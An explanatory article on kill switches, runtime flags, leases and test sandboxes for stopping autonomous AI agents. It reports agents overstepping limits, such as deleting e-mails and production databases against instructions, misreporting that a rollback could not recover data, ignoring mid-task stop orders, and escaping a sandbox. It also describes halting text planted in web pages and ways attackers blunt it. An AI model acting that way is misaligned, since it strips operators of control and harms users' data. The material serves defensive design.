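# Kill switches and production-like test sandboxes for autonomous AI agents

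## How an agent runs and what it means to stop it

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model's output specifies an action, the software carries it out through a tool, and the result goes into the model's next input, until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, change database records, write and run code, and move money. Agents do these things faster than people can review them, so operators need ways to limit the damage when an agent goes wrong. A kill switch is a control that stops a running agent from acting, on an operator's order or an automatic trigger, so that a fault has less time to do harm. A staging sandbox is an isolated environment made to resemble the real one. Operators use it before or between releases to find faults and practise stopping the agent, because mistakes there should do no harm.

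Researchers do not agree on exactly what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only systems that could, among other things, reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, choose among their tools and write to a computer. Stopping an agent is a problem because it has write access. Unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which is text that a person may ignore, an agent's actions leave side effects, meaning changes outside the agent such as a sent e-mail, a payment or a deleted database row.

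### One refund, step by step

An imaginary retailer runs an agent to handle refunds. A customer, Anna, writes that a £40 kettle in her order arrived broken. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the loop, sends the model service a block of text containing the retailer's standing instructions, Anna's message, and descriptions of the available tools (one looks up orders, one issues refunds, one sends e-mail). Another company typically runs the model service. The reply contains a tool call, a structured request to run the order look-up with Anna's order number.

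So far nothing outside the conversation has changed. "The model never runs anything," as Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* puts it. The harness reads the request, checks it against any permission rules the retailer has set, and runs the look-up using a credential (a password or digital key that opens an account or service). It adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This time the model replies with a call to the refund tool for £40. The harness passes the call to the retailer's payment provider using the retailer's key, and the provider returns a reference number. On the third pass, the model produces an e-mail to Anna. On the fourth, it produces plain text with no tool call, and the loop ends.

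Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Codex's requests to the model are stateless, so the harness resends the conversation each time instead of relying on the model service to store it. In this design, the model does nothing between requests. The harness keeps the agent running by sending the next request and running the next tool. Preventing both ends the loop, but work that the loop already started may continue.

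### The parts that a stop must reckon with

*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that "the program" to be stopped in a deployed system is several programs. One runs the model, others link it to its tools, and behind those links are the outside services that do the work. Each can respond differently to a stop command.

When the model service fails to answer, a harness may wait and retry, or switch to a backup model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based mainly on building one desktop harness, lists a known fault in which a stop arrives during this wait and the harness treats it as another failure. Tools often run as separate processes, which can keep running after the harness stops reading their output. Joshi also notes that a tool can start after a stop if the harness checks for stops only once per pass through the loop. Checking before every tool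 start and every model request prevents this.

An agent can act outside its own processes through credentials, queues and sub-agents. The payment key still works after the harness has exited. The payment provider may hold an accepted refund in a queue until its next batch. The refund agent may also have started a sub-agent, a second agent with its own credential, to handle a suspicious claim. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) adds scheduled tasks and programs that the agent launched. It also describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so that stopping the agent would trigger the task.

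All of this runs on a machine, or more often a rented part of one, with software that keeps the agent running. The infrastructure company Cloudflare calls this layer the runtime and distinguishes it from the harness. The runtime determines where an agent runs and how it continues after interruptions, while the harness determines what it does on each turn. This ability to continue is useful in normal operation, but during a stop it can restart a process that somebody has just ended. Joshi gives an example, though with weaker evidence than for most of the catalogue, in which a marker left over from a crash remains after a deliberate stop, and after a restart the harness continues the work that the person had stopped.

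### Suspend, terminate, revoke, roll back, undo

Suppose the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions, and the new wording leads the agent to refund whole orders when only one item was faulty. By the time a supervisor notices, Ben has received £200 instead of £40. Carla's refund, also too large, is still in the payment provider's queue. The agent has not yet opened Dev's ticket. The supervisor can do five different things that people loosely call stopping or reversing the agent.

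| Action | What it means | Ben (money received) | Carla (payment in queue) | Dev (ticket unopened) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Stop the agent but keep its state, for examination and perhaps resumption | Still has £160 too much | Payment goes out unless someone cancels it | Ticket waits; the agent could resume |
| Terminate | End the agent's processes for good | Still has £160 too much | Payment goes out unless someone cancels it | Ticket waits for a person or a new agent |
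| Revoke access | Make the agent's credentials invalid | Still has £160 too much | Payment probably goes out, since the provider has accepted it | Agent may open the ticket, but its refund call fails |
| Roll back | Put an earlier version of the agent back into service | Still has £160 too much | Payment goes out unless someone cancels it | Old instructions apply, and Dev gets the right sum |
| Undo | Reverse a side effect or make up for it | Retailer tries to recover £160 | Retailer cancels the payment, if the provider allows it | Agent is still running and overpays Dev |

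Whether a stop counts as suspension depends on where the agent's state is stored. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service whose first version kept the harness, the session record and the workspace in one container (a self-contained package of running software), so a container failure lost the session. Anthropic then moved the record into a separate log, which a new harness can read to resume from the last event. With such a log, the retailer can kill the harness and still only suspend the agent. A suspension can also become a termination. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), deleting a sandbox in NVIDIA's OpenShell runtime cuts off its supervisor, after which a frozen agent cannot resume.

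Revocation does not require the agent's cooperation. *Law at the Speed of AI* likens it to a principal ending an agent's authority at common law, and cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt on why termination can be the worse choice, since it may be costly in a high-stakes setting or the agent may resist. On that account, revocation reaches every credential derived from the original one, including those of sub-agents. Zhu and Wang (2026) are more guarded in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. They argue that revoking a named token leaves open whether derived credentials still work, whether some service has cached an earlier permission, and what happens to work that another system has already accepted. The two accounts can both be right, because revocation reaches derived credentials only where the system that issues them tracks the derivation, and tracking cannot recall a message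 that has already been sent. Zhu and Wang construct a case in which the controller receives a successful cancellation, revokes the initiating token and sees the local process exit, but a remote worker then completes the action from a message already in its queue, as would happen with Carla's refund.

A rollback deals with the cause of the fault. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which five other national cyber agencies co-wrote, recommends keeping versions so that operators can return to "known-good agent behaviours". An agent's version includes its model, instructions and tools as well as its code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that a tool server can widen what an agent can do by changing its tool descriptions, without a code deployment (building, checking and rolling out new software). Restoring the previous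 code would not reverse that change. A rollback by code deployment also takes time, during which the agent keeps overpaying. This is one reason to use a runtime flag, a setting stored outside the code that the software reads while it runs.

Undoing a side effect takes another action, which somebody has to carry out. How hard that is depends on whether the side effect has passed its commit point, after which the tool that made it cannot withdraw it on its own. Lu warns that shutdown cannot necessarily undo an external effect, and Zhu and Wang exclude rollback from what their method certifies. The retailer can ask Ben for £160, but he can refuse, and an e-mail that promised him the money stays in his inbox.

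Suspension, termination and revocation can each serve as a kill switch, while rollback and undo are used for repair. In the refund case, the sensible order is to suspend the agent, try to cancel Carla's payment, restore the old instructions, write to Ben, and only then let the agent open Dev's ticket. Messaging the agent to stop is not an adequate substitute for a kill switch, because whether it stops then depends on the model's next output. *The Law of Stop* requires controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of agents, accepts a kill switch, a platform-level suspension or an equivalent, provided that halting "actually stops the ongoing work".

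### Development, staging and production

Software teams usually keep three environments. In development, engineers write the software and try pieces of it, often on their own machines. Staging is a shared environment that resembles production closely enough for a full trial. Production is the live environment, with real customers, data and money. A trial in staging, with invented customers and a simulated payment provider, might have exposed the faulty refund instructions before they did harm in production.

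The word "sandbox" is used on both sides of this division. It can mean a restricted environment for an agent that is doing real work. Anthropic uses the word this way for the place where its hosted agents run code and edit files. Codex also has a sandbox in this sense, which Bolin says applies to the shell tool that Codex supplies, while tools from other sources must enforce their own limits. A sandbox can also be a copy of production used for testing. The Australian guidance uses both senses, recommending sandbox environments for testing before production and sandboxing as a way to restrict deployed agents.

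A wall can keep the refund agent out of the retailer's payroll files, but it must let the agent reach the payment provider, because issuing refunds is its job, and wrong refunds go through the same connection as right ones. In a rehearsal copy, that connection leads to a service double, a stand-in for the real payment provider, so no money moves. A rehearsal copy still needs its own wall, because an agent that searches for any route to its goal may find one that leads out of the simulation. Lu's design for test environments puts the sandbox inside an outer boundary whose controls stay in force even when testers relax the ones inside.

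### Whose agent, and whose switch

A model provider or a government can also halt the retailer's agent by cutting off access to its model. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would suspend both models for all customers and keep its other models available. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

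For a refund agent built on Fable 5, such a withdrawal would have been a crude stop. The model's replies would have ceased, perhaps after a payment but before the e-mail explaining it. The payment key would have stayed valid and the queue would have kept moving. A harness with a backup model from another company might have continued with little interruption. A provider's withdrawal also affects every customer of the model, including the many whose agents were behaving well.

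Lawmakers have mostly focused on developers. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the companies behind the most powerful AI systems to maintain a working technical means of shutting them down. The article also raises the question of who should shut down AI inside purchased software, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. An organisation that runs its own agents benefits more from having its own switch, because it can stop one agent while the others keep working. Existing products let operators choose how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account.

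An operator can have such a switch and still not know what happens after someone presses it. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard signal to interrupt a program, while a harness was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end and made its side effect. The harness then exited with the code for success. This happened in all three trials. The trials covered one harness in one mode, tested by the person who built it, so they don't show how common the fault is. They do show that a harness can report a stop before the last side effect lands, so the message on the screen may not reflect the stop latency, which is the time from the stop order to that side effect.

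A buyer would have trouble finding this out from public documents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index of 30 products. An organisation that means to rely on a kill switch therefore has to work out for itself how soon after the order the side effects stop, and how it can know that before an incident.

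## Stopping an agent by runtime flag instead of code deployment

Once the supervisor notices that the refund agent is overpaying, the retailer can stop the refunds by deploying code or changing a runtime flag. Deployment is usually slower, and the engineers have to understand the fault before they can write a fix.

### The two routes, step by step

To deploy a fix, an engineer finds the cause of the problem and writes a change, which a colleague reviews. An automated system then builds and tests the new version. The release system installs it on a few machines first, to limit the harm from a bad release, and on the rest once those look healthy. Finally, the old processes drain, meaning they finish their current work and exit. A web server drains quickly because page requests are short, but an agent may be partway through a task of several hundred tool calls. If the release system lets it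 finish, the old version keeps issuing refunds after the new one is in place.

Stopping an agent with a flag takes fewer steps. An operator changes a stored value, such as setting `refund_agent_enabled` from true to false. The store sends the new value to the machines running the agent, and the harness reads it before the next action and suspends the agent. Engineers still had to write, review, test and deploy the code that reads the flag, but they did so weeks or months before the incident. Datadog's *Kill Switches*, the documentation of a commercial flag service, tells customers to deploy the check before enabling the flag in production.

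Few measured times are available for either route. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* advises keeping a local copy of the settings and refreshing it at short intervals, so that agents respond to a change "within seconds". In Datadog's service, a change takes effect at the next configuration refresh, but the kill-switch instructions don't give a time for this. Both sources are product documentation, and neither reports a test. AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), an account of a conference talk by the backend engineer Sachin Gupta, proposes targets of under five minutes for a shutdown and under 30 minutes for returning to an earlier prompt, as starting points only.

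An off switch built in advance can take as long to arrive as a quick deployment. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report on a June 2025 outage, describes a switch that Google's engineers had already built for the feature that failed. The switch was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the outage began, and the rollout finished within 40 minutes of the start. Engineers spent some of that time finding the cause. Even so, an operator who counts on a switch working within seconds needs to have timed it.

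### How many actions get through

How much the faster route is worth depends on the agent's speed and on how long the fault goes unnoticed:

```
further side effects = rate × (detection time + decision time + delivery time)
                       + actions in flight
```

Detection time runs from the first wrong action until a person or monitor detects it. Decision time runs from detection to the stop order, and delivery time runs from the order until the harness stops starting new actions. Actions in flight are those that have started by then but not yet taken effect.

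Suppose that an agent makes two writes a second, that its operators need 180 seconds to detect the fault and decide to stop, and that nothing is in flight. A deployment that takes 20 minutes allows 2 × (180 + 1,200) = 2,760 writes. A flag that takes five seconds allows 2 × (180 + 5) = 370. Of those 370 writes, 360 come before the order, so no switch of any speed could have prevented them. The result changes a good deal with the time that people take:

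| Time to detect and decide | Writes with a 20-minute deployment | Writes with a 5-second flag | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,420 | 30 | 99% |
| 180 seconds | 2,760 | 370 | 87% |
| 1 hour | 9,600 | 7,210 | 25% |

The flag prevents the same 2,390 writes in every row because it shortens only the time taken to deliver the stop command. An operator who already has a five-second flag gains almost nothing from a one-second flag and would do better to work on detecting faults sooner.

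In an extreme case from Gupta's talk, two of four cooperating agents reportedly fell into a loop that lasted eleven days and cost $47,000, until a billing threshold exposed it. If the money was spent evenly, stopping the loop by flag instead of a 20-minute deployment would have saved only about $60. The talk also simulates how the same fault might unfold with an automatic monitor. A guard on the rate of tool calls raises an alert after 15 seconds, an operator presses the switch at 22 seconds, the running processes read the flag at 26, and the cost levels off at 30. AI Engineer labels this timeline as illustrative, so it is not evidence that anyone achieves 30 seconds in practice. But the largest saving does come from the monitor, which cuts detection from days to seconds, so that the flag only has to stop the agents.

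The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that all writes are equally harmful, but a runaway loop may speed up, and deleting one database can do more harm than sending a thousand wrong e-mails.

### How a running agent learns of the change

The five seconds depend on how the new value gets from the store to the harness. If the harness polls the store every ten seconds, a change takes five seconds on average and ten at worst to arrive, plus the time the request takes. At two writes a second, that delay allows ten more writes on average and 20 at worst. Shorter intervals increase traffic. A thousand harnesses polling every second send a thousand requests a second, and nearly all of them return an unchanged value.

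With pushed updates, the store keeps a connection open to each harness and sends each new value immediately, so delivery takes about as long as a message takes to cross the network. However, a harness receives nothing both when the flag is unchanged and when the connection is dead, so a push design also needs a regular signal from the store, or an occasional poll, to distinguish the two.

In both designs, the harness normally keeps the latest value in its own memory. It can then check the value before every tool call without the noticeable delay that network requests would add, but the cached value is only as current as the last successful update.

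An updated flag has no effect unless the software reads it. The talk reported by AI Engineer describes harnesses that read the flag only at the start of a session, so a later shutdown doesn't affect conversations already under way. A parent agent can also follow every flag while its sub-agents bypass the check by calling tools directly. If a service between the harness and the model caches replies, it may return one that the model produced under the old settings, even after the operator has changed them.

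The harness also needs a fallback for when it cannot read the flag because the store is down or the network has failed. Datadog's sample code falls back to `true`, which keeps the feature running, and the accompanying advice explains that a connectivity problem should not switch a feature off by accident. That is sensible for a product-recommendation panel on a shop's website, but for the refund agent it means the control fails open, so the agent keeps acting when it cannot check whether it has permission. The retailer would want the control to fail closed, so that the agent refuses to act, and would therefore set the fallback to `false`. An engineer who copies the sample unchanged gets a kill switch that needs a working network, and a network fault may be part of the emergency.

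Changing the fallback closes only some of this gap, because the fallback applies only when the harness has no value at all. A harness that received "true" an hour ago still has it in memory and may keep using it for as long as the store is unreachable.

### Leases

A lease deals with the old value by giving it an expiry time. The store grants the agent permission to act for a short period, and the permission lapses unless the harness renews it. The operator then stops the agent by refusing renewal, and a broken network has the same effect a little later. In outline, for a ten-second lease:

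```
lease_end = 0                       # no permission at the start

every 3 seconds, in the background:
    asked_at = clock()
    reply = ask_store("may the refund agent act?")
    if reply is "yes":  lease_end = asked_at + 10 seconds
    if reply is "no":   lease_end = 0
    if no reply:        change nothing, and let the lease run out

before every model request and every tool call:
    if clock() >= lease_end:  suspend the agent
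    else:                     go ahead
```

The ten-second lease starts when the harness sends its request. A "yes" can take several seconds to arrive on a slow network, and if the lease started on arrival, the agent could act for longer than the store had allowed. The store returns "yes" only before the operator's order, and the harness sends each request before the store replies, so every lease ends at most ten seconds after the order. The clock has to measure elapsed time, because a computer's time of day can jump when somebody corrects it.

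If the network between the store and the agent fails just as the operator orders a stop, an agent with a ten-second lease may start new actions for up to ten more seconds, or 20 writes at two per second. An agent that keeps using a cached "true" makes 1,200 writes if the failure lasts ten minutes. The lease also lets the operator know that the agent has started nothing new since the tenth second, even though the agent can't send confirmation during the failure.

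The guarantee covers only the start of an action, so a payment that began at 9.9 seconds may land at 12. Also, if the machine pauses the process between the lease check and the call, the process can resume a minute later and make the call on an expired lease. A gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that can allow, hold or refuse each call, avoids this second problem if it checks the lease when the call arrives.

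A lease makes the agent depend on the store. Agents renew every three seconds, so the lease always has roughly seven to ten seconds left. A five-second interruption therefore has no effect, but one longer than ten seconds stops every agent the store controls, including those working properly. A store that is available 99.9% of the time is unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Those minutes may stop no agents if they are spread over many brief interruptions, but a single outage of that length would leave the whole fleet idle for nearly all of it. Lengthening the lease to 60 seconds lets agents keep working through longer interruptions, but it raises the number of writes that can follow a stop order during a network failure from 20 to 120. The retailer has to compare the harm from a minute of wrong refunds with the harm from making customers wait a minute, and for refunds, waiting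 usually does less harm. Waiting would be worse for an agent that passes emergency calls to ambulance crews, so a short lease there could do more harm than the faults it guards against.

### Switching off one capability

Operators may hesitate to stop an agent if they can only shut down the whole agent. AWS advises against taking an entire agent offline when one feature misbehaves, and recommends separate flags for individual tools, which a gateway enforces without a redeployment. The retailer could switch off the refund tool and leave order look-up and e-mail running, so the agent could still answer Dev's questions about his parcel. Operators risk less by switching off one tool, so they should be able to decide faster.

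The guidance warns that an agent can fail altogether if a tool disappears. Engineers should decide in advance what the agent will do without each tool, test that fallback as carefully as the normal behaviour, and monitor how often agents use it. In AWS's example, the agent searches by keyword when it can't search by meaning. In the talk reported by AI Engineer, an agent that loses permission to send e-mail during a conversation offers to draft the message for the user to send.

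A narrow flag works only if the operator knows which capability is at fault. It also leaves the agent running, and an agent with several tools may look for another way to reach its goal. If the retailer turns off the refund tool but the agent can still issue store credit, the agent may overpay customers in store credit instead. When the cause is unclear, it is safer to stop the whole agent first and restore individual tools later.

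### Knight Capital, 2012

The best-documented case for a fast stop comes from share trading and involved no language model. On 1 August 2012, an automated order router at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

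Knight had written new code for the router and installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere in the software and did not test Power Peg again. The new code reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that flag set, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

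The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Its technology staff tried to find and repair the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made the problem worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers too and the flag now activated it there. The SEC does not say when this happened, so its share of the loss is unknown. The episode still shows a danger of deploying code to stop an agent that the containment formula leaves out, which is that engineers under pressure may misjudge the cause and deploy a change that adds to the harm. An operator can halt the router without knowing why it is misbehaving.

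Knight's router made four million executions in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. If that average had held from the beginning, a stop that reached the router five seconds after a three-minute period to detect and decide would have limited the damage to about 275,000 executions. A successful 20-minute deployment after the same three minutes would have allowed about 2 million. The lower figure is still large, and it assumes a faster decision than Knight made.

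Much of the SEC's criticism concerns detection and decision. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about the router that included the error "Power Peg disabled". Trading did not open until 9:30, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where it came from, and their monitoring tool lagged under the load and sent no automatic warnings. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million per second, reaching about $6.65 billion in total, so an automatic stop at that limit might have acted almost at once. Knight already had similar automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading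 group.

Knight also shows that reusing a flag can do damage. The old code started because engineers had given an existing flag a second meaning. A stop flag for an agent therefore needs a name and a meaning that no one reuses, and engineers should delete code that a flag should no longer trigger.

### An inbox and two databases

Three incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026 test the case more directly. In the first, the stop took too long to reach the agent. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her e-mail and told it to confirm before acting. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she wrote that she could not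 stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. In a later message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), she said that it stopped only when she had killed all the processes on that machine. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input.

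Yue saw the fault as it happened and decided at once to stop the agent, but the deletions continued because her order had no quick way to reach the harness. A flag that she could set from her phone, and that the harness read before each command, would very probably have saved e-mails. OpenClaw's developers took a different approach at around the same time. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 2026.2.24 extended the list of phrases that count as an order to stop, adding "please stop" and equivalents in other languages, among others. This is more reliable than hoping that the model will comply, since ordinary software recognises the phrase, but a frightened user must still type one of the right phrases. One of the messages in Yue's screenshots was a question about what was going on, which a list of stop phrases would probably not include.

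To prevent the data loss in the Replit case, a flag would have had to stop the agent before it acted. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent in July 2025 when it deleted his production database. He wrote in a post on 18 July, quoted by LatestLY (2025), that this happened during a "code freeze and shutdown", meaning that he had told the agent to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion two days later and wrote that it "should never be possible". The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback could not recover the data, but a rollback did recover it.

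A stop order after the deletion would have achieved nothing. Lemkin had declared his freeze only as an instruction in a conversation. It would have held if he had used a flag that removed the agent's permission to write to the database. According to Fortune (2025), Replit has since introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risk to live code. The separation is the most important of these changes because it protects the data even if the user forgets to declare a freeze.

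On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Crane. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume containing production data at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Crane says the deletion took one call and nine seconds.

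A stop flag could not have prevented this. The damage came from a single action, so somebody would have had to detect the fault before that action ran. Even if the harness had checked a flag just before the call, the call would have gone ahead, because nobody yet had a reason to set the flag.

Both companies propose remedies that act earlier or later than a stop. Crane calls for credentials that work only for a particular operation and environment, and claims that Railway offered none. Railway's Abdelwahab partly disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says Railway did offer credentials limited to one project or environment, but the one used here had the widest scope available, and the process of creating it had not made the choice clear. He also says Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the programming interface that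 the agent used deleted at once. Railway has since given the interface the same delay. This moves the commit point back by two days, so people lose nothing if they notice the fault within that time. PocketOS first fell back on a three-month-old backup, but *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both later said the data was restored.

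Most of the accounts come from the people who suffered the loss or from the companies whose products were involved, and three well-publicised cases cannot show how often a flag would help. They do show two kinds of fault. A flag can limit a long run of harmful actions, such as Yue's deletions, if somebody is watching, but a single irreversible act calls for limits that are already in place. Even *The AI Kill Switch you actually need* (Casalboni, 2026), written for the flag vendor Unleash, accepts that a simple flag would not have stopped the OpenAI models that escaped a test sandbox in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

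### When the fast route spreads the mistake

Deployments are slow partly because engineers stage them deliberately, to have time to notice a fault while it affects only a few machines. A flag that reaches every machine in seconds removes that protection. Google's outage of June 2025 is the strongest evidence for this objection to runtime flags.

Google Cloud sends each request from customers' software through a system called Service Control, which checks permissions and quotas. On 29 May Google added a new quota check to it and released the code region by region. Nothing went wrong during the release, because the faulty part of the code would run only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did. On 12 June somebody inserted a policy with blank fields. Policies travelled by a different route from code, and this one reached every region within seconds. The new check could not handle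 the blanks, and Service Control crashed around the world. According to the text copied by Ventrata, engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The remedy was an off switch prepared in advance, but it took up to 40 minutes, far longer than the policy had taken to spread.

During recovery, so many Service Control processes restarted at once in the larger regions that they overloaded the database they depended on, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Google promised to roll out global settings in steps, with time to check them along the way, and to put changes to critical software behind feature flags that are off by default. Google concluded that a flag would have let it catch the error in staging. The outage is therefore evidence for using flags, but also against changing settings everywhere at once.

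A stop flag can avoid much of this danger if engineers restrict what it can do. Google's policy was a piece of data with several fields, and some combinations of them led into code that had never run. A stop flag needs only two values, and engineers can build the fast channel so that it only carries changes from permission to refusal. A mistaken change can then do no worse than leave agents idle. Retailers would still regard an idle fleet on a busy day as an outage, which is a reason to give each agent and tool its own flag, but they would not have to recover money or data afterwards. The harness should treat any value it cannot interpret as a refusal. Google plans to do the opposite in its own system and let requests through when a check fails, which is reasonable for a service that harms customers mainly by being unavailable.

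Restoring agents' permission to run is more dangerous than revoking it, so an operator can stop every agent at once but should bring them back a few at a time, as in a slow code deployment. A thousand agents resuming in the same second could overload a payment provider, much as Google's restarting processes overloaded their database. If the diagnosis was wrong, the agents would also all repeat the fault together.

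Engineers can also run the stop path before they need it. Google's faulty code was fully rolled out without ever running, and the same will happen to the branch of a stop check that blocks the agent if nobody sets the flag to false. Datadog recommends testing a kill switch in staging before relying on it in production. AI Engineer points out that one test at installation isn't enough, because a later configuration change can break a working switch. Even a change that only turns something off can trigger code that has never run, as happened in Cloudflare's December 2025 outage.

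## Where a stop can be enforced

In the refund example, the harness read the runtime flag and suspended the agent, but a stop can also take effect elsewhere. The possible places, from the model outwards, are the text the model reads, the harness, the gateway, the services that accept the agent's credentials, the model service, the process or virtual machine in which the agent runs, and the network. A stop at any of them blocks some actions and leaves others possible, so an operator needs to know where a given switch acts.

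### Asking the agent to stop

The simplest stop order is a message in the agent's context (the text the harness sends to the model). *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how often agents comply with a stop order that arrives mid-task.

Each agent logged in to a server, checked its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes with commands the agent chose, and wrote a summary. After the first or second command, a notice told any automated agent to issue no more commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. In half the runs the notice appeared at the end of the command's output, where a real server could put it. In the other half it arrived as a message in the conversation.

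Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, stopped in none of the 40 runs. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. No agent mentioned the notice when it was in the command output. All 20 agents that received it in the conversation mentioned it but carried on, so an agent's acknowledgement of an order is not evidence that it has stopped. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%) with the notice in the command output, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20 on the same setup. Both models always finished the task without a notice, so Gemini was not simply ending early. With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate is wide, from 56% to 94%.

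These models are old (OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024), but a further experiment by Munirathinam, on a simulated task, included the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini stopped in all 20 runs, while none of the other five models, including Sonnet 5, stopped in more than five. A newer model is therefore not necessarily easier to stop by message, and changing the model behind an agent may also change how the agent responds to a stop order.

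### Halting a stranger's agent

Tests on other recent models address a different problem, which is how to stop an agent that someone else runs. Suppose such an agent is collecting customers' personal details from the retailer's website. The retailer has no access to the agent's harness, credentials or machine, but it controls the pages the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) calls a control inside the agent or its serving system an internal kill switch, and one that works only through the agent's surroundings an external kill switch. Its benchmark, KillBench, tests external switches made of text on a web page.

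KillBench has 550 harmful prompts in eight scenarios, including harassment, misinformation and scanning websites for weaknesses. Lee and colleagues placed the halting text on the second page that each agent visited, so every agent that had not already refused its task received it. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents comply with a message that reaches them. A real agent might never open the page containing the text, so a website's actual success rate at stopping agents would be lower.

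Among agents that received the text, the best version, which an automated search selected from 100 candidates, halted 47% on average. A hand-written command to stop halted 46%, and a warning that cited computer-misuse laws halted 23%. Models differed widely. Across all the texts, GPT-5.2 halted in 46% of cases and Google's Gemma 4 in 9%. An attacker can also make the text less effective by telling the agent in its standing instructions to ignore such notices, which cut the best text's success against Grok-4.3 from 71% of all runs to 31%. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between these figures mean little.

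The texts also halted agents that were doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of a set of harmless tasks when the pages contained no halting text, 22% with the text from the automated search, and less than 1% with the hand-written command. A shop that put such text on every page would turn away most of its customers' shopping agents. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting it to sensitive pages, such as account settings and bulk exports. This would affect fewer harmless agents, but those that visit the sensitive pages could still be halted.

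The retailer doesn't need to persuade its own refund agent to stop, because it controls the software around the model. However, KillBench points to a risk for the retailer. A customer or a hostile website could put halting text where the agent will read it, and the agent might stop when the retailer wants it to continue.

### A check in the harness

Munirathinam also tested a stop that does not depend on the model. Software in the harness searched every tool result for the marker at the start of the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one, before the model received another turn. It stopped all 120 runs across six models. Without this software, the models stopped in only 28 of 120 runs on the same task and took 195 further actions in total. Munirathinam points out that the software's result follows from the design, because the model has no part in the decision. The experiment does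 confirm that the software worked with six models' ways of calling tools, and it stopped none of the 60 runs that had no halt notice.

This version of the check is triggered by a marker in tool results, so anyone who can write the marker into a web page or file the agent reads can stop the agent. An operator's own switch can avoid this problem by using a flag or lease that reaches the harness through a separate channel.

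A stop check in the harness blocks new tool calls and model requests from the next time it runs. It does not stop a tool that has already started, or a sub-agent whose own loop has no check. The check also fails if the harness hangs while waiting for a tool, because the code that would stop the agent never runs. An agent that can run commands on its own machine may be able to edit the harness or start a second copy without the check.

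### The gateway

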